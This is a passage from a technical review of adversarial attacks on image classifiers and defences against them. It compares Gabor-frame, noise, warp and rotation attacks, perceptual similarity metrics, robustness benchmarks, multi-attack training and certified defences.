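A Gabor frame is a collection of such patterns, made by sliding a smooth bump, the window, across the image and multiplying it by waves. It contains more patterns than there are pixels, so the patterns overlap, unlike the waves of the Fourier transform or the DCT. If Ψ is the matrix that measures how strongly noise δ contains each pattern, the attack requires

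δᵀMδ ≤ ε_G², with M = Ψ*DΨ.

Here Ψ* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ, and D is a diagonal matrix that gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with the others. The noise patterns that satisfy this condition fill an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by a different amount along each axis.

The search adapts PGD to the ellipsoid. Each step follows M⁻¹g instead of the gradient g, so it favours the ellipsoid's long directions. If the noise leaves the ellipsoid, the projection moves it to the nearest point inside.

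To set ε_G, Kouni and colleagues start from an L-infinity budget ε. For n pixels, the allowed noise fills a cube with sides of length 2ε and a volume of (2ε)ⁿ. Setting the ellipsoid's volume equal to this gives, to a close approximation,

ε_G = ε · √(2n/(πe)) · (πn · det M)^(1/(2n)).

The volume of an ellipsoid depends only on the product of its half-axes. An ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but it reaches ten times as far. If the gradient of the loss is (1, 1), the best step within the circle raises the loss by about 1.4, and the best step within the ellipse raises it by 10. The ellipse gives the stronger attack for about 94% of gradient directions, all except those very close to the short axis.

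In a space with thousands of dimensions, shrinking most axes slightly allows one axis to be much longer at the same volume. If an attacker shrinks 3,071 of the 3,072 half-axes for a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1%, the last one can be more than 21 times as long.

Volume matching doesn't work for rotations. The rotated versions of an image form a curve in image space, and a curve has zero volume, so the L-infinity budget with the same volume would be zero.

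### How long is the Gabor ellipsoid?

Kouni and colleagues don't report the half-axes of their ellipsoid, but their published settings allow a small calculation. Their window is a bump as wide as the image. It appears at every position in two versions, one plain and one that switches sign from pixel to pixel.

Apply the same recipe to a row of eight pixels, with windows that wrap around at the ends. The plain window consists almost entirely of waves with zero and one cycle, and the sign-switching version of waves with three and four. Neither contains much of the two-cycle wave, so noise in that wave uses up little of the budget. (The weights in D all come out equal here.) Compared with a sphere of the same volume and radius 1, the half-axes are:

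| Cycles in the wave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-axis | 0.42 | 0.70 | 4.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The attacker can add the two-cycle pattern +, +, −, −, +, +, −, − at 2.9 times ε. If the matching L-infinity attack can change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, this attack can change every pixel by 23.

The imbalance grows with the width of the image. In a row of 32 pixels, the longest half-axis is nearly 1,500 times the shortest, compared with about 12 times in a row of eight. An attack that used the full range allowed would ruin the image, yet the published examples look acceptable. Probably the search stops far inside the limit, or the code differs from the published description.

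### What the Gabor attack's lead is worth

The Gabor attack transfers much better than both attacks Kouni and colleagues compared it with. The table gives average success rates on models other than the one used to build the noise. The defended models come from RobustBench, and Fourier PGD is the frequency-based baseline. The budgets shown are for the two baselines, and the Gabor attack's budget is matched to them by volume.

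| Target models | Budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 8/255 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 16/255 | 96.9% | 89.6% | 77.6% |
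| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

The Gabor attack and AutoAttack succeeded almost equally often on the source model. Kouni and colleagues say the Gabor attack transferred better to other models because its patterns match sensitivities that different networks share.

Larger noise could also explain the Gabor attack's results. The paper doesn't report L2 or L-infinity norms for the final noise, only SSIM, a similarity score, for a few sample images. The Gabor attack scores slightly better than the baselines on these images, which is some evidence against much larger noise, but a few selected images aren't enough to determine the average over the test set.

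The results of doubling the budget also suggest that the budgets were only loosely matched. AutoAttack's success rate rose by about ten points on ImageNet and 20 on the defended CIFAR-100 models, while the Gabor attack's never changed by more than 1.3 points. A ceiling could explain this where the Gabor attack's success rate was already near 97%, but not where it was 63%. The volume-matched budget therefore doesn't seem to limit the Gabor attack, and a comparison at equal budget means little if the budget doesn't limit both attacks.

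AutoAttack is also a weak baseline for transfer tests, because Croce and Hein designed it to measure the robustness of a model whose gradients the attacker can use. It only has to make that model err, and one of its component attacks searches for the smallest noise that does so. The resulting image may lie just across the source model's decision boundary, where other models still classify it correctly. Kouni and colleagues didn't compare against any of the transfer attacks that average gradients over altered copies of an image.

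A better test would measure the pixel norms of the Gabor noise and give a transfer attack an equal L-infinity or L2 budget. If the Gabor attack still led by 30 points or more, its choice of patterns would be a much more convincing explanation for the lead.

### Equal similarity scores

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window. For a window with mean brightness μ and variance σ² in each image, and covariance σ_xy between them, it is

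SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [ (μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂) ].

The constants c₁ and c₂ are small, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Two identical windows score 1.

SSIM measures the visibility of noise better than a norm does, because it takes the surrounding pixels into account. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 8/255, up or down at random. The L-infinity norm is the same whether the image is a set of black and white stripes or a uniform grey patch, but the SSIM score is not. It is about 0.998 on the stripes, where the noise is hard to see, and about 0.48 on the grey patch, where it shows clearly.

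But SSIM fails on small shifts. When stripes one pixel wide move sideways by one pixel, the mean and variance stay the same, but every bright pixel lines up with a dark one. The covariance becomes negative and the score falls to about −0.996, close to the minimum of −1, although the two pictures look the same. Matching a shift attack and a noise attack by SSIM would therefore allow far too much noise on finely textured images.

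LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what a neural network computes from the two images. At every position in each layer, it scales the network's outputs to length 1. It then collects all of these into one long list φ, adjusted for the size of each layer, and measures the distance

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

For example, if two channels at one position have outputs of 3 and 4, the scaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. Outputs of 6 and 8 give the same scaled values, so strengthening both outputs by the same factor adds no distance. Outputs of 4 and 3 give 0.8 and 0.6, which is a distance of 0.28 from the original pair, because the balance between the features has changed.

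Laidlaw and colleagues turned LPIPS into a budget for attacks. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) may change the pixels in any way, and it maximises

margin of the wrong label − λ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε ).

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until the result fits the budget. Because one budget covers every kind of change, the attacker doesn't have to choose between noise and warps in advance. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 attack or a warp was also vulnerable to LPA. The images vulnerable to L2 noise and those vulnerable to warps only partly overlapped, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the damage from noise and rotation is roughly additive.

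*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether imperceptible changes can mislead similarity scores based on neural networks, such as LPIPS, as they mislead classifiers. If they can, an attacker who optimises against LPIPS might find images that look wrong to a person but score as close to the original. Laidlaw and colleagues partly checked for this by including their own LPIPS-bounded attacks in their study of what people could see.

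LPIPS also works poorly for large rotations because it compares features at matching positions. A photograph rotated by 30° will probably get a high distance from the original even if people can still recognize the object in it.

### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how perceptible each attack was by showing people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original image and an attacked one, in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between. People then said whether the two images were the same or different, and the share of "different" answers is the attack's perceptibility. For identical pairs, 4.1% of answers were "different".

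The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. One attack added L-infinity noise, another added L2 noise, and two used LPIPS budgets. The other three were stAdv, which warps the image, an attack that shifts colours, and a JPEG attack, which adds bounded noise to the DCT coefficients of a compressed image.

LPIPS computed with AlexNet predicted the average perceptibility of these attacks with a correlation of 0.94, better than SSIM or L2 distance. Even an AlexNet with random weights predicted perceptibility better than L2 distance did, so part of the advantage comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

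Laidlaw and colleagues then chose sizes at which the attacks were about equally visible and tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. This is the most direct comparison of pixel, geometric and frequency attacks at equal visibility. The table gives the networks' accuracy at the medium attack size.

| Training | Untouched | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | JPEG attack | stAdv warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
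| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| On L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% |
| On the JPEG attack | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% |
| On warps | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% |

Every attack reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero, so attacks of this size can't be ranked on it. Against a network trained on the same attack, L2 noise lowers accuracy by 34 points and L-infinity noise by 26, compared with 12 for warps and 10 for the JPEG attack. Part of this gap may come from the tests, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of noise with AutoAttack, which searches more thoroughly than the single attacks they used for the others.

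The ranking of the attacks changes with the network's training. The network trained on L-infinity noise keeps 55.7% accuracy under that noise but only 4.6% under warps that are no easier to see. An attacker would therefore do much better with a warp against a system known to have had standard adversarial training, while noise is the greater problem for a defender who expects warps.

These sizes may not be equally visible when the attacks target other networks, such as undefended classifiers. Laidlaw and colleagues made the images for the human study by attacking networks trained against each attack. Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that noise made by attacking such networks has more low-frequency content than noise made by attacking standard ones. People see the lower-frequency noise more easily.

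The method also can't determine how much noise is equivalent to a 10° rotation, because anyone would immediately call the rotated image "different". Any noise that people always notice would count as equally visible, from faint grain to noise that completely hides the picture. For the same reason, a visibility test is of little use for assessing an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

### What people still recognise

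Researchers can also match attacks by how well people recognize the altered images. They would strengthen each attack until the share of objects people named correctly fell to, say, 95%, then compare the classifier's errors at those strengths.

This rule gives most attackers far larger budgets. A dog is still recognisable upside down, so a rotation could reach 180°, and people can name objects under noise well above 8/255. With budgets this large, a standard network would classify almost no images correctly under either attack. The 30° grid search already cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.8%. The limit also depends on the label, because turning a handwritten 6 by 180° makes it a 9.

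Researchers mostly limit the strength of these attacks by roughly whether the image is still recognizable. Sehwag and colleagues gave each of their 24 transformations a range meant to avoid degrading the image, such as 30° for rotation. A standard ImageNet network averaged 21.4% accuracy across all 24, but that average depends on 24 separate judgements about what is acceptable. If coarse noise leaves 0.1% accuracy and another transformation leaves much more, the range for coarse noise may have been more generous.

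### Equal difficulty for a trained network

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measure an attack's strength by how well adversarial training defends against it, which requires almost no human judgement. For each attack and size, they train networks on that attack and record the best accuracy any of them reaches against it.

An attack's smallest size is the largest one at which the trained network still does about as well as an ordinary network does on untouched images (within 3 points of 87% on ImageNet-100). Its largest size is the point at which the trained network falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. From this range, Kang and colleagues pick six sizes whose accuracies come closest to those for six sizes of L-infinity noise. A model's score against the attack is

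100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training on that attack).

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained against the attack. If the model's accuracies add up to 240 points and the trained networks' accuracies add up to 400, the model scores 60.

The wide range of sizes mattered because a network trained on L2 noise seemed to resist small warps almost as well as any network could, but it failed against larger ones. Testing only one small size would have suggested that its robustness carried over to warps in general.

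Kang and colleagues averaged the scores over six attacks that the models hadn't trained on: L1 noise, which limits the summed change; warps; the JPEG attack; simulated fog and snow; and Gabor noise, which lays Gabor patterns over the picture and is unrelated to the frame attack. For networks trained on L-infinity noise, the results were:

| Training budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
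|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against L-infinity noise | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average against six other attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Training on L-infinity noise of up to 4/255 helps against both that noise and other attacks. Beyond 8/255, the network gets better at resisting L-infinity noise but worse at resisting everything else. Training on L2 noise reached a higher average score, 50.7. These scores measure how much of a defence carries over to other attacks. They can't rank the attacks by strength, because the calibration deliberately makes the attacks about equally strong.

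### The revised benchmark

The revised version of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (originally 2019), has 19 attacks and a simpler score. Each attack runs PGD on its own settings, such as the displacements of a warp or the brightness of each snowflake, within a limit that means something different for each attack. The score is a model's plain average accuracy under eight of the attacks, at the middle of three attack sizes. A human study checked that images attacked at this size still show the same thing, so the calibration now depends more on whether people can recognize the images than on how difficult the attacks are.

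The pixel column in the next table uses the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that RobustBench uses this budget for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues used PGD rather than RobustBench's own test, AutoAttack, which would probably give somewhat lower figures. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

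| ImageNet model | Untouched | Noise, 4/255 | Warp | JPEG attack | Gabor noise | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L-infinity noise | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
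| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity noise | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 52.6% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every image wrong under pixel noise but resists warps better than any of the noise-trained models. DINOv2 does even better on warps and has the highest average. Its accuracy under pixel noise is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 27.7% for the same noise. A ranking by accuracy under pixel noise would put these two models below all four noise-trained ones. They are also larger and more accurate on untouched images, which probably accounts for some of their lead on warps.

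Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training on L2 noise as a stronger baseline than training on L-infinity noise. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, the support for that advice depends on the JPEG attack. The L2-trained network leads by 3.9 points on average across all eight attacks, but without the JPEG attack it averages 10.2%, compared with 10.4% for the L-infinity-trained network. An average over several attacks depends on which ones it includes, even if each has a sensible size.

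The choice of matching rule should follow from the question, and the table below lists what each rule can answer.

| What is held equal | What the comparison can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Whether noise limited to certain frequencies does more or less damage than unrestricted noise | How noise compares with rotations, shifts or warps |
| Volume of the allowed set | Whether two attackers have equally large sets of noise patterns to choose from | How far each can move the image; anything about rotations |
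| SSIM | How attacks compare when noise is less visible on texture than on smooth areas | The effect of small shifts, which it can score as drastic changes |
| LPIPS | How noise, warps and colour changes compare at similar average visibility | The effect of large rotations; visibility when an attack misleads the score itself |
| Visibility to people | Which attack does more damage without being noticed | The strength of attacks that anyone would notice |
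| Recognition by people | Which attack causes more errors that a person wouldn't make | Which attack is easier to hide |
| Difficulty for a trained network | Whether a defence carries over to other attacks | Which attack is stronger |

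## What protects against these attacks, and what can be proved?

A defence against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. Worst-of-10 training and voting help with rotations, anti-aliasing and crop selection help with small shifts, and adversarial training helps with pixel noise. Defending against all of these requires combining methods, which can reduce accuracy against each attack. High accuracy under attack may also only mean that the attack's search was weak. For some transformations, researchers can rule this out with a proof, though the strictest proofs work best on small images and narrow ranges of transformation.

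### Training against several attacks

The direct approach is to attack each training image in several ways. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied one version that trains on the attacked copy with the highest loss and another that trains on the average loss across the copies. They argue from theory and experiments that robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another.

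A made-up example shows how robustness to noise can conflict with robustness to shifts. Suppose one pixel is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Each of 10,000 other pixels averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 10,000 pixels gives the right label about 98% of the time. A one-pixel shift hardly changes this average, but noise of 0.03 per pixel reverses its sign on most images. The single pixel still gives the right label under that noise, but a shift replaces it with unrelated content. The best weighted sum of the single pixel and this average is right about 82% of the time under either attack, compared with at least 98% for a classifier that has to withstand only one of the attacks.

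Two kinds of noise can also require different defences. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Tramèr and Boneh combined an L-infinity budget of 4/255 with an L1 budget of 7.84. The L-infinity budget allows small changes to all 3,072 values, for a total of up to 48, while the L1 budget caps the total change at 7.84, enough to move about eight values from black to white.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from new random points, so their robust accuracies might be lower under a more thorough test. The paper's own training method, MSD, combines the attacks at each step by trying an update under each norm and keeping the one that raises the loss most.

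### Noise training helps with warps but not rotations

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, measured how training on PGD noise affects robustness to two geometric attacks. One moves each pixel separately, up to a maximum distance. The other changes the six parameters of an affine transformation, which can rotate, shift, scale and shear the image. As the number of PGD steps used in training increased, accuracy under pixel displacement rose on all three datasets, while accuracy under affine transformations tended to fall.

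The table gives their CIFAR-10 scores, each an average accuracy over several attack strengths.

| Training | Pixel noise | Warps | Affine transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| On pixel noise | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| On warps and affine transformations together | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| On the attack with the highest loss | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| On the average loss | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
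| Pareto training | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

The gain may not extend to large warps, against which Kang and colleagues' noise-trained network failed.

The last column is less reliable because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for affine transformations, and gradients work badly for rotations. Under Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, the standard and noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks both scored 6% or less, so the conflict on CIFAR-10 may be weaker than it appears in the table.

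Sun and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference in which pixels most affect a network's output. In noise-trained networks, these pixels were relatively few and lay along the outlines of objects, while in networks trained on affine transformations they were spread over more of the image. This explanation fits the results, but the results don't show that the difference causes the conflict.

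Pareto training is their attempt at a compromise. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The method weights four losses, one on the untouched image and one for each attack. At each training step, it chooses the weights αᵢ that minimise

Σ E[ (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)² ], summed over all pairs of losses.

The weights must add up to 1, and the weighted attack losses must add up to a chosen number r. A higher r gives robustness more emphasis. The sum is small when the weighted losses are about equal, which keeps one strong attack from dominating. For example, with only two losses, 2.0 and 0.5, and no requirement on r, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would make each weighted loss 0.4.

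In the table, Pareto training beats plain averaging by less than two points on each attack. It helps more when the noise used in training is too strong. With a noise budget of 16/255, accuracy on untouched images was 56.4% with plain averaging and 71.7% with Pareto training at r = 4.0. Pareto training also scored eight points higher against affine transformations and almost the same against noise and warps.

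### Filters and denoisers

Attack noise often stands out from a photograph at high frequencies, so a defender can try to filter it out before classification. An attacker can counter this by including the filter when computing the attack, as Xiao and colleagues did with a blur, or by keeping the noise at low frequencies, as Sharma and colleagues did against a trained denoiser.

A more elaborate filter, FACE, compresses an image's frequency bands by different amounts and then reconstructs the image. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34. Accuracy was 93.4% on untouched images and 0.0% under noise within the usual L-infinity and L2 budgets.

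*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for a denoiser that receives both the pixels and the wavelet sub-bands. A transformer combines the two at three scales and outputs a cleaned image. Once the denoiser is trained, the classifier is retrained on its output. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with this defence scored between 83.3% and 84.1% under four pixel attacks with a test budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The paper's adversarially trained comparison network scored between 58.8% and 64.8%.

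Pramanick and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker with its weights could compute gradients through it and the classifier together. Accuracy was 84.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 83.3% under PGD, although PGD's many small steps normally do much more damage than a single step. Such similar scores would be expected if the attacks targeted the classifier alone and the denoiser then removed the noise. The 83% is therefore evidence about an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and accuracy could fall a long way under an attack on the whole system.

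### Networks that read DCT coefficients

Another defence builds the frequency transform into the network. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed DCT of 8 × 8 blocks. Each block has 64 coefficients for each of three colours, so the next layer receives 192 channels.

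The DCT is a fixed linear operation, and ordinary PGD on the pixels computes exact gradients through it, so this defence is tested against an attacker who knows about it. To find out which part of the transform matters, Liao and colleagues also built networks that had the same structure but learned some or all of the 192 filters from data. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, under L-infinity noise.

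| First layers of the ResNet-18 | Untouched | Noise, 0.003 | Noise, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layers | 80.2% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| 192 learned filters | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| Three slowest DCT filters, the rest learned | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| Slowest quarter from the DCT, the rest learned | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| All 192 from the DCT | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

Most of the gain comes from three filters, which compute each block's average value in the three colour channels. When Liao and colleagues used the highest-frequency quarter of the DCT filters instead of the lowest-frequency quarter, accuracy was 54.4% and 10.1%. Reliable low-frequency information therefore seems to help more than the transform as a whole.

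These budgets are small, however. Even the larger one, which halves the DCT network's accuracy, is only about 2.6/255, a third of the common 8/255. Liao and colleagues also ran PGD on the coefficients, limiting changes to 0.003 of their range. Accuracy fell to 5.6% for the DCT version of ResNet-18 and 0.0% for the ordinary one. But this limit allows pixel changes of up to 0.122, nearly four times 8/255, so the result mainly reflects a larger budget.

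### Sending each image to a specialist

Threat-aware frequency decoupling (TaFD) tries to avoid conflicts between defences by handling different attacks in separate parts of the network. Xie and colleagues explain the conflict geometrically. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. To tell two classes apart, the network must respond to some direction u in image space, so g · u must be at least some constant C. The shortest such g has length C/‖u‖. If the network must also be insensitive to all changes within a set of directions V, such as small colour changes, the shortest g has length C/dist(u, V), where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the nearest point of V.

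Take u = (3, 4) and C = 1, and let V be the first axis. The shortest gradient is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. If its first component must be zero, the shortest gradient is (0, 0.25), with length 0.25. For small ε, L2 noise of length ε can then raise the loss by 0.25ε instead of 0.2ε. The argument also applies to a very small rotation, which changes an image along one direction. But the argument compares the lowest possible sensitivities, and a trained network's sensitivities may be far enough above them that it can improve against both attacks at once.

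TaFD works in two stages:

1. **Diagnosis.** During training, the method summarises how each attack's images spread their energy over low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour. It groups attacks with similar summaries, and a small network learns to predict the group from an image.
2. **Dispatch.** At several points in the main network, a Fourier transform splits the internal features into frequencies. A mask chosen for the predicted group keeps some frequencies and weakens others, and a convolution reserved for that group processes the result. An ordinary convolution runs in parallel for all images.

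Xie and colleagues trained and tested with seven attacks, two that add noise and five that change colours. They used six groups, so most attacks had a group that handled almost nothing else. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. RAMP is an earlier method for training against several kinds of noise.

| Attack | Average-loss training | RAMP | TaFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 51.3% | 76.9% |
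| L-infinity noise, 8/255 | 7.3% | 25.5% | 13.6% |
| L2 noise, 0.5 | 24.3% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| ACE (colour) | 30.3% | 2.9% | 37.4% |
| ALA (lightness) | 44.9% | 8.7% | 51.2% |
| HSVAdv (hue and saturation) | 26.2% | 3.3% | 33.4% |
| ReColorAdv (colour) | 16.7% | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| RetouchUAA (retouching) | 29.8% | 1.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of the seven | 25.6% | 13.3% | 31.9% |

TaFD has the best average accuracy of the three defenses, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best, and TaFD's accuracy is then at most 13.6%. That limit is still higher than those of the other two, 7.3% and 1.8%. On Tiny ImageNet with the same kind of network, however, TaFD averaged 12.2%, below an earlier method's 14.1%.

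None of the seven attacks moves the image's content. A second experiment included stAdv's warps. In that experiment, TaFD beat average-loss training by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, but by 19 points on CIFAR-10 with a small hybrid transformer. Xie and colleagues did not test rotations.

The frequency masks account for less than half of the improvement. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 26.0% with no grouping, 29.4% with separate specialists but no Fourier transform or masks, and 31.9% with the full method. The masks raised accuracy under L2 noise by ten points but lowered it slightly under L-infinity noise.

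Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how TaFD works and tries to send images to the wrong specialist. This attacker pursues two goals at once:

misclassification + λ · wrong group.

As λ grew, the diagnosis failed on almost all images attacked with L-infinity noise or ReColorAdv. Yet the network's accuracy stayed at or above its level at λ = 0 for all seven attacks. Xie and colleagues suggest that noise reshaped to fool the diagnosis resembles what the new specialist was trained to resist, and that fooling the diagnosis conflicts with fooling the network.

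The second explanation weakens the test as evidence for the defence. An attacker needs only a wrong label, and the extra goal uses up part of a fixed noise budget, so the ordinary attack at λ = 0 was the strongest one tried. That attack already accounts for the routing, but it follows the gradient of a smooth substitute because the switch between specialists is abrupt and has no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues do not report two more demanding tests: an attack that aims for whichever specialist handles the noise worst, and a gradient-free search such as Square Attack.

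### Bounding every rotated image

A certificate proves that no transformation in a stated range changes a classifier's label. Anti-aliased networks can have such a guarantee for cyclic shifts by design, but rotations usually require a separate calculation for each image. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, do it in four steps:

1. Split the range of angles into many narrow pieces.
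2. For each piece, compute the lowest and highest value that every pixel can take.
3. Pass these intervals through the network, layer by layer.
4. Certify the image if, for every piece, the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

For step 3, suppose a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.5 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The next layer takes that interval as its input. The result is a proof, unlike GeoRobust's "verified" label, which relies on an estimated slope.

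Interpolation makes it hard to compute tight bounds for rotations. With pixel noise, every pixel value can change by up to the same ε, so the allowed images form a box. In a rotated image, each pixel is computed from neighbouring pixels in the original, and both the neighbours and their weights change with the angle, so the rotated images form a curve in image space. A box around that curve also contains many images that no rotation can produce. If the network misclassifies any of them, certification fails even if every rotated image is classified correctly.

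Interval arithmetic widens the box further. For a point between 0.2 and 0.4 of the way from one white pixel to another, the true value is always 1. The first pixel's weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second's between 0.2 and 0.4. If the calculation treats the weights separately, their sum can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. Splitting the range of positions in half narrows the bounds for each half to 0.9 and 1.1. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds, but the number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter. Dividing each of four parameters into a hundred pieces gives 100 million combinations.

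DeepG, a verifier from 2019, gets tighter bounds by expressing them in terms of the transformation's parameters. Yang, Laurel and colleagues use plain intervals, which are looser but much faster to compute. They save the most time by computing the interpolation weights once and reusing them for every image, since the weights depend only on the transformation and the image size. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, their method took 0.47 seconds per image, compared with 78 seconds for DeepG.

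### Training a network to be provable

The speed allows a network to learn from the bounds during training. At each step, the method draws a random angle θ and a narrow interval around it, and minimises

κ · (loss on the image rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst scores within the interval).

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy and the second tightens the bounds. In the table, "certified" is the share of test images with a proof. The DeepG figures are for networks trained on PGD noise and augmented images, and each figure covers only 100 images.

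| Images | Range in either direction | Untouched | Certified | DeepG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 86.0% |
| MNIST | Both shifts 2 pixels | 99.2% | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 1°, scaling 1%, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 71.3% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
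| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scaling 2% | 33.1% | 21.3% | – |

On the same 100 CIFAR-10 images that DeepG used, certified training reached 65% for the 10° rotations and 49% for the combination of four changes, at least matching DeepG on both.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the images become more complex or the attacker gets more parameters. On CIFAR-10, fewer images can be certified against four barely visible changes combined than against a 10° rotation alone. An image may lack a certificate because the bounds are too loose, even if no attack on it exists. The true accuracy under attack therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best search. Each proof also covers only one way of rotating an image in software, here with bilinear interpolation and black filling.

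Certified training worked better on a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For rotations of up to 2°, the bounds for an ordinarily trained network covered the whole 180° range of steering angles. After certified training, the bounds were 5.4° wide on average, and the average error on unrotated images fell from 6.1° to 5.4°. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, reduced that error further, to 4.9°, but left the bounds about as wide as before.

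### Proof by random sampling

Randomised smoothing turns a vote like Engstrom and colleagues' into a guarantee. The classifier changes a parameter of the image at random many times, using a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, it remains the most common one for every change in the parameter smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

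where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 20° and p = 0.9, this gives 25.6°. In the worst case, all the errors lie on one side, beyond 25.6°, where 10% of the random angles fall. An attacker would have to rotate the picture by the full 25.6° before half of the random angles landed there.

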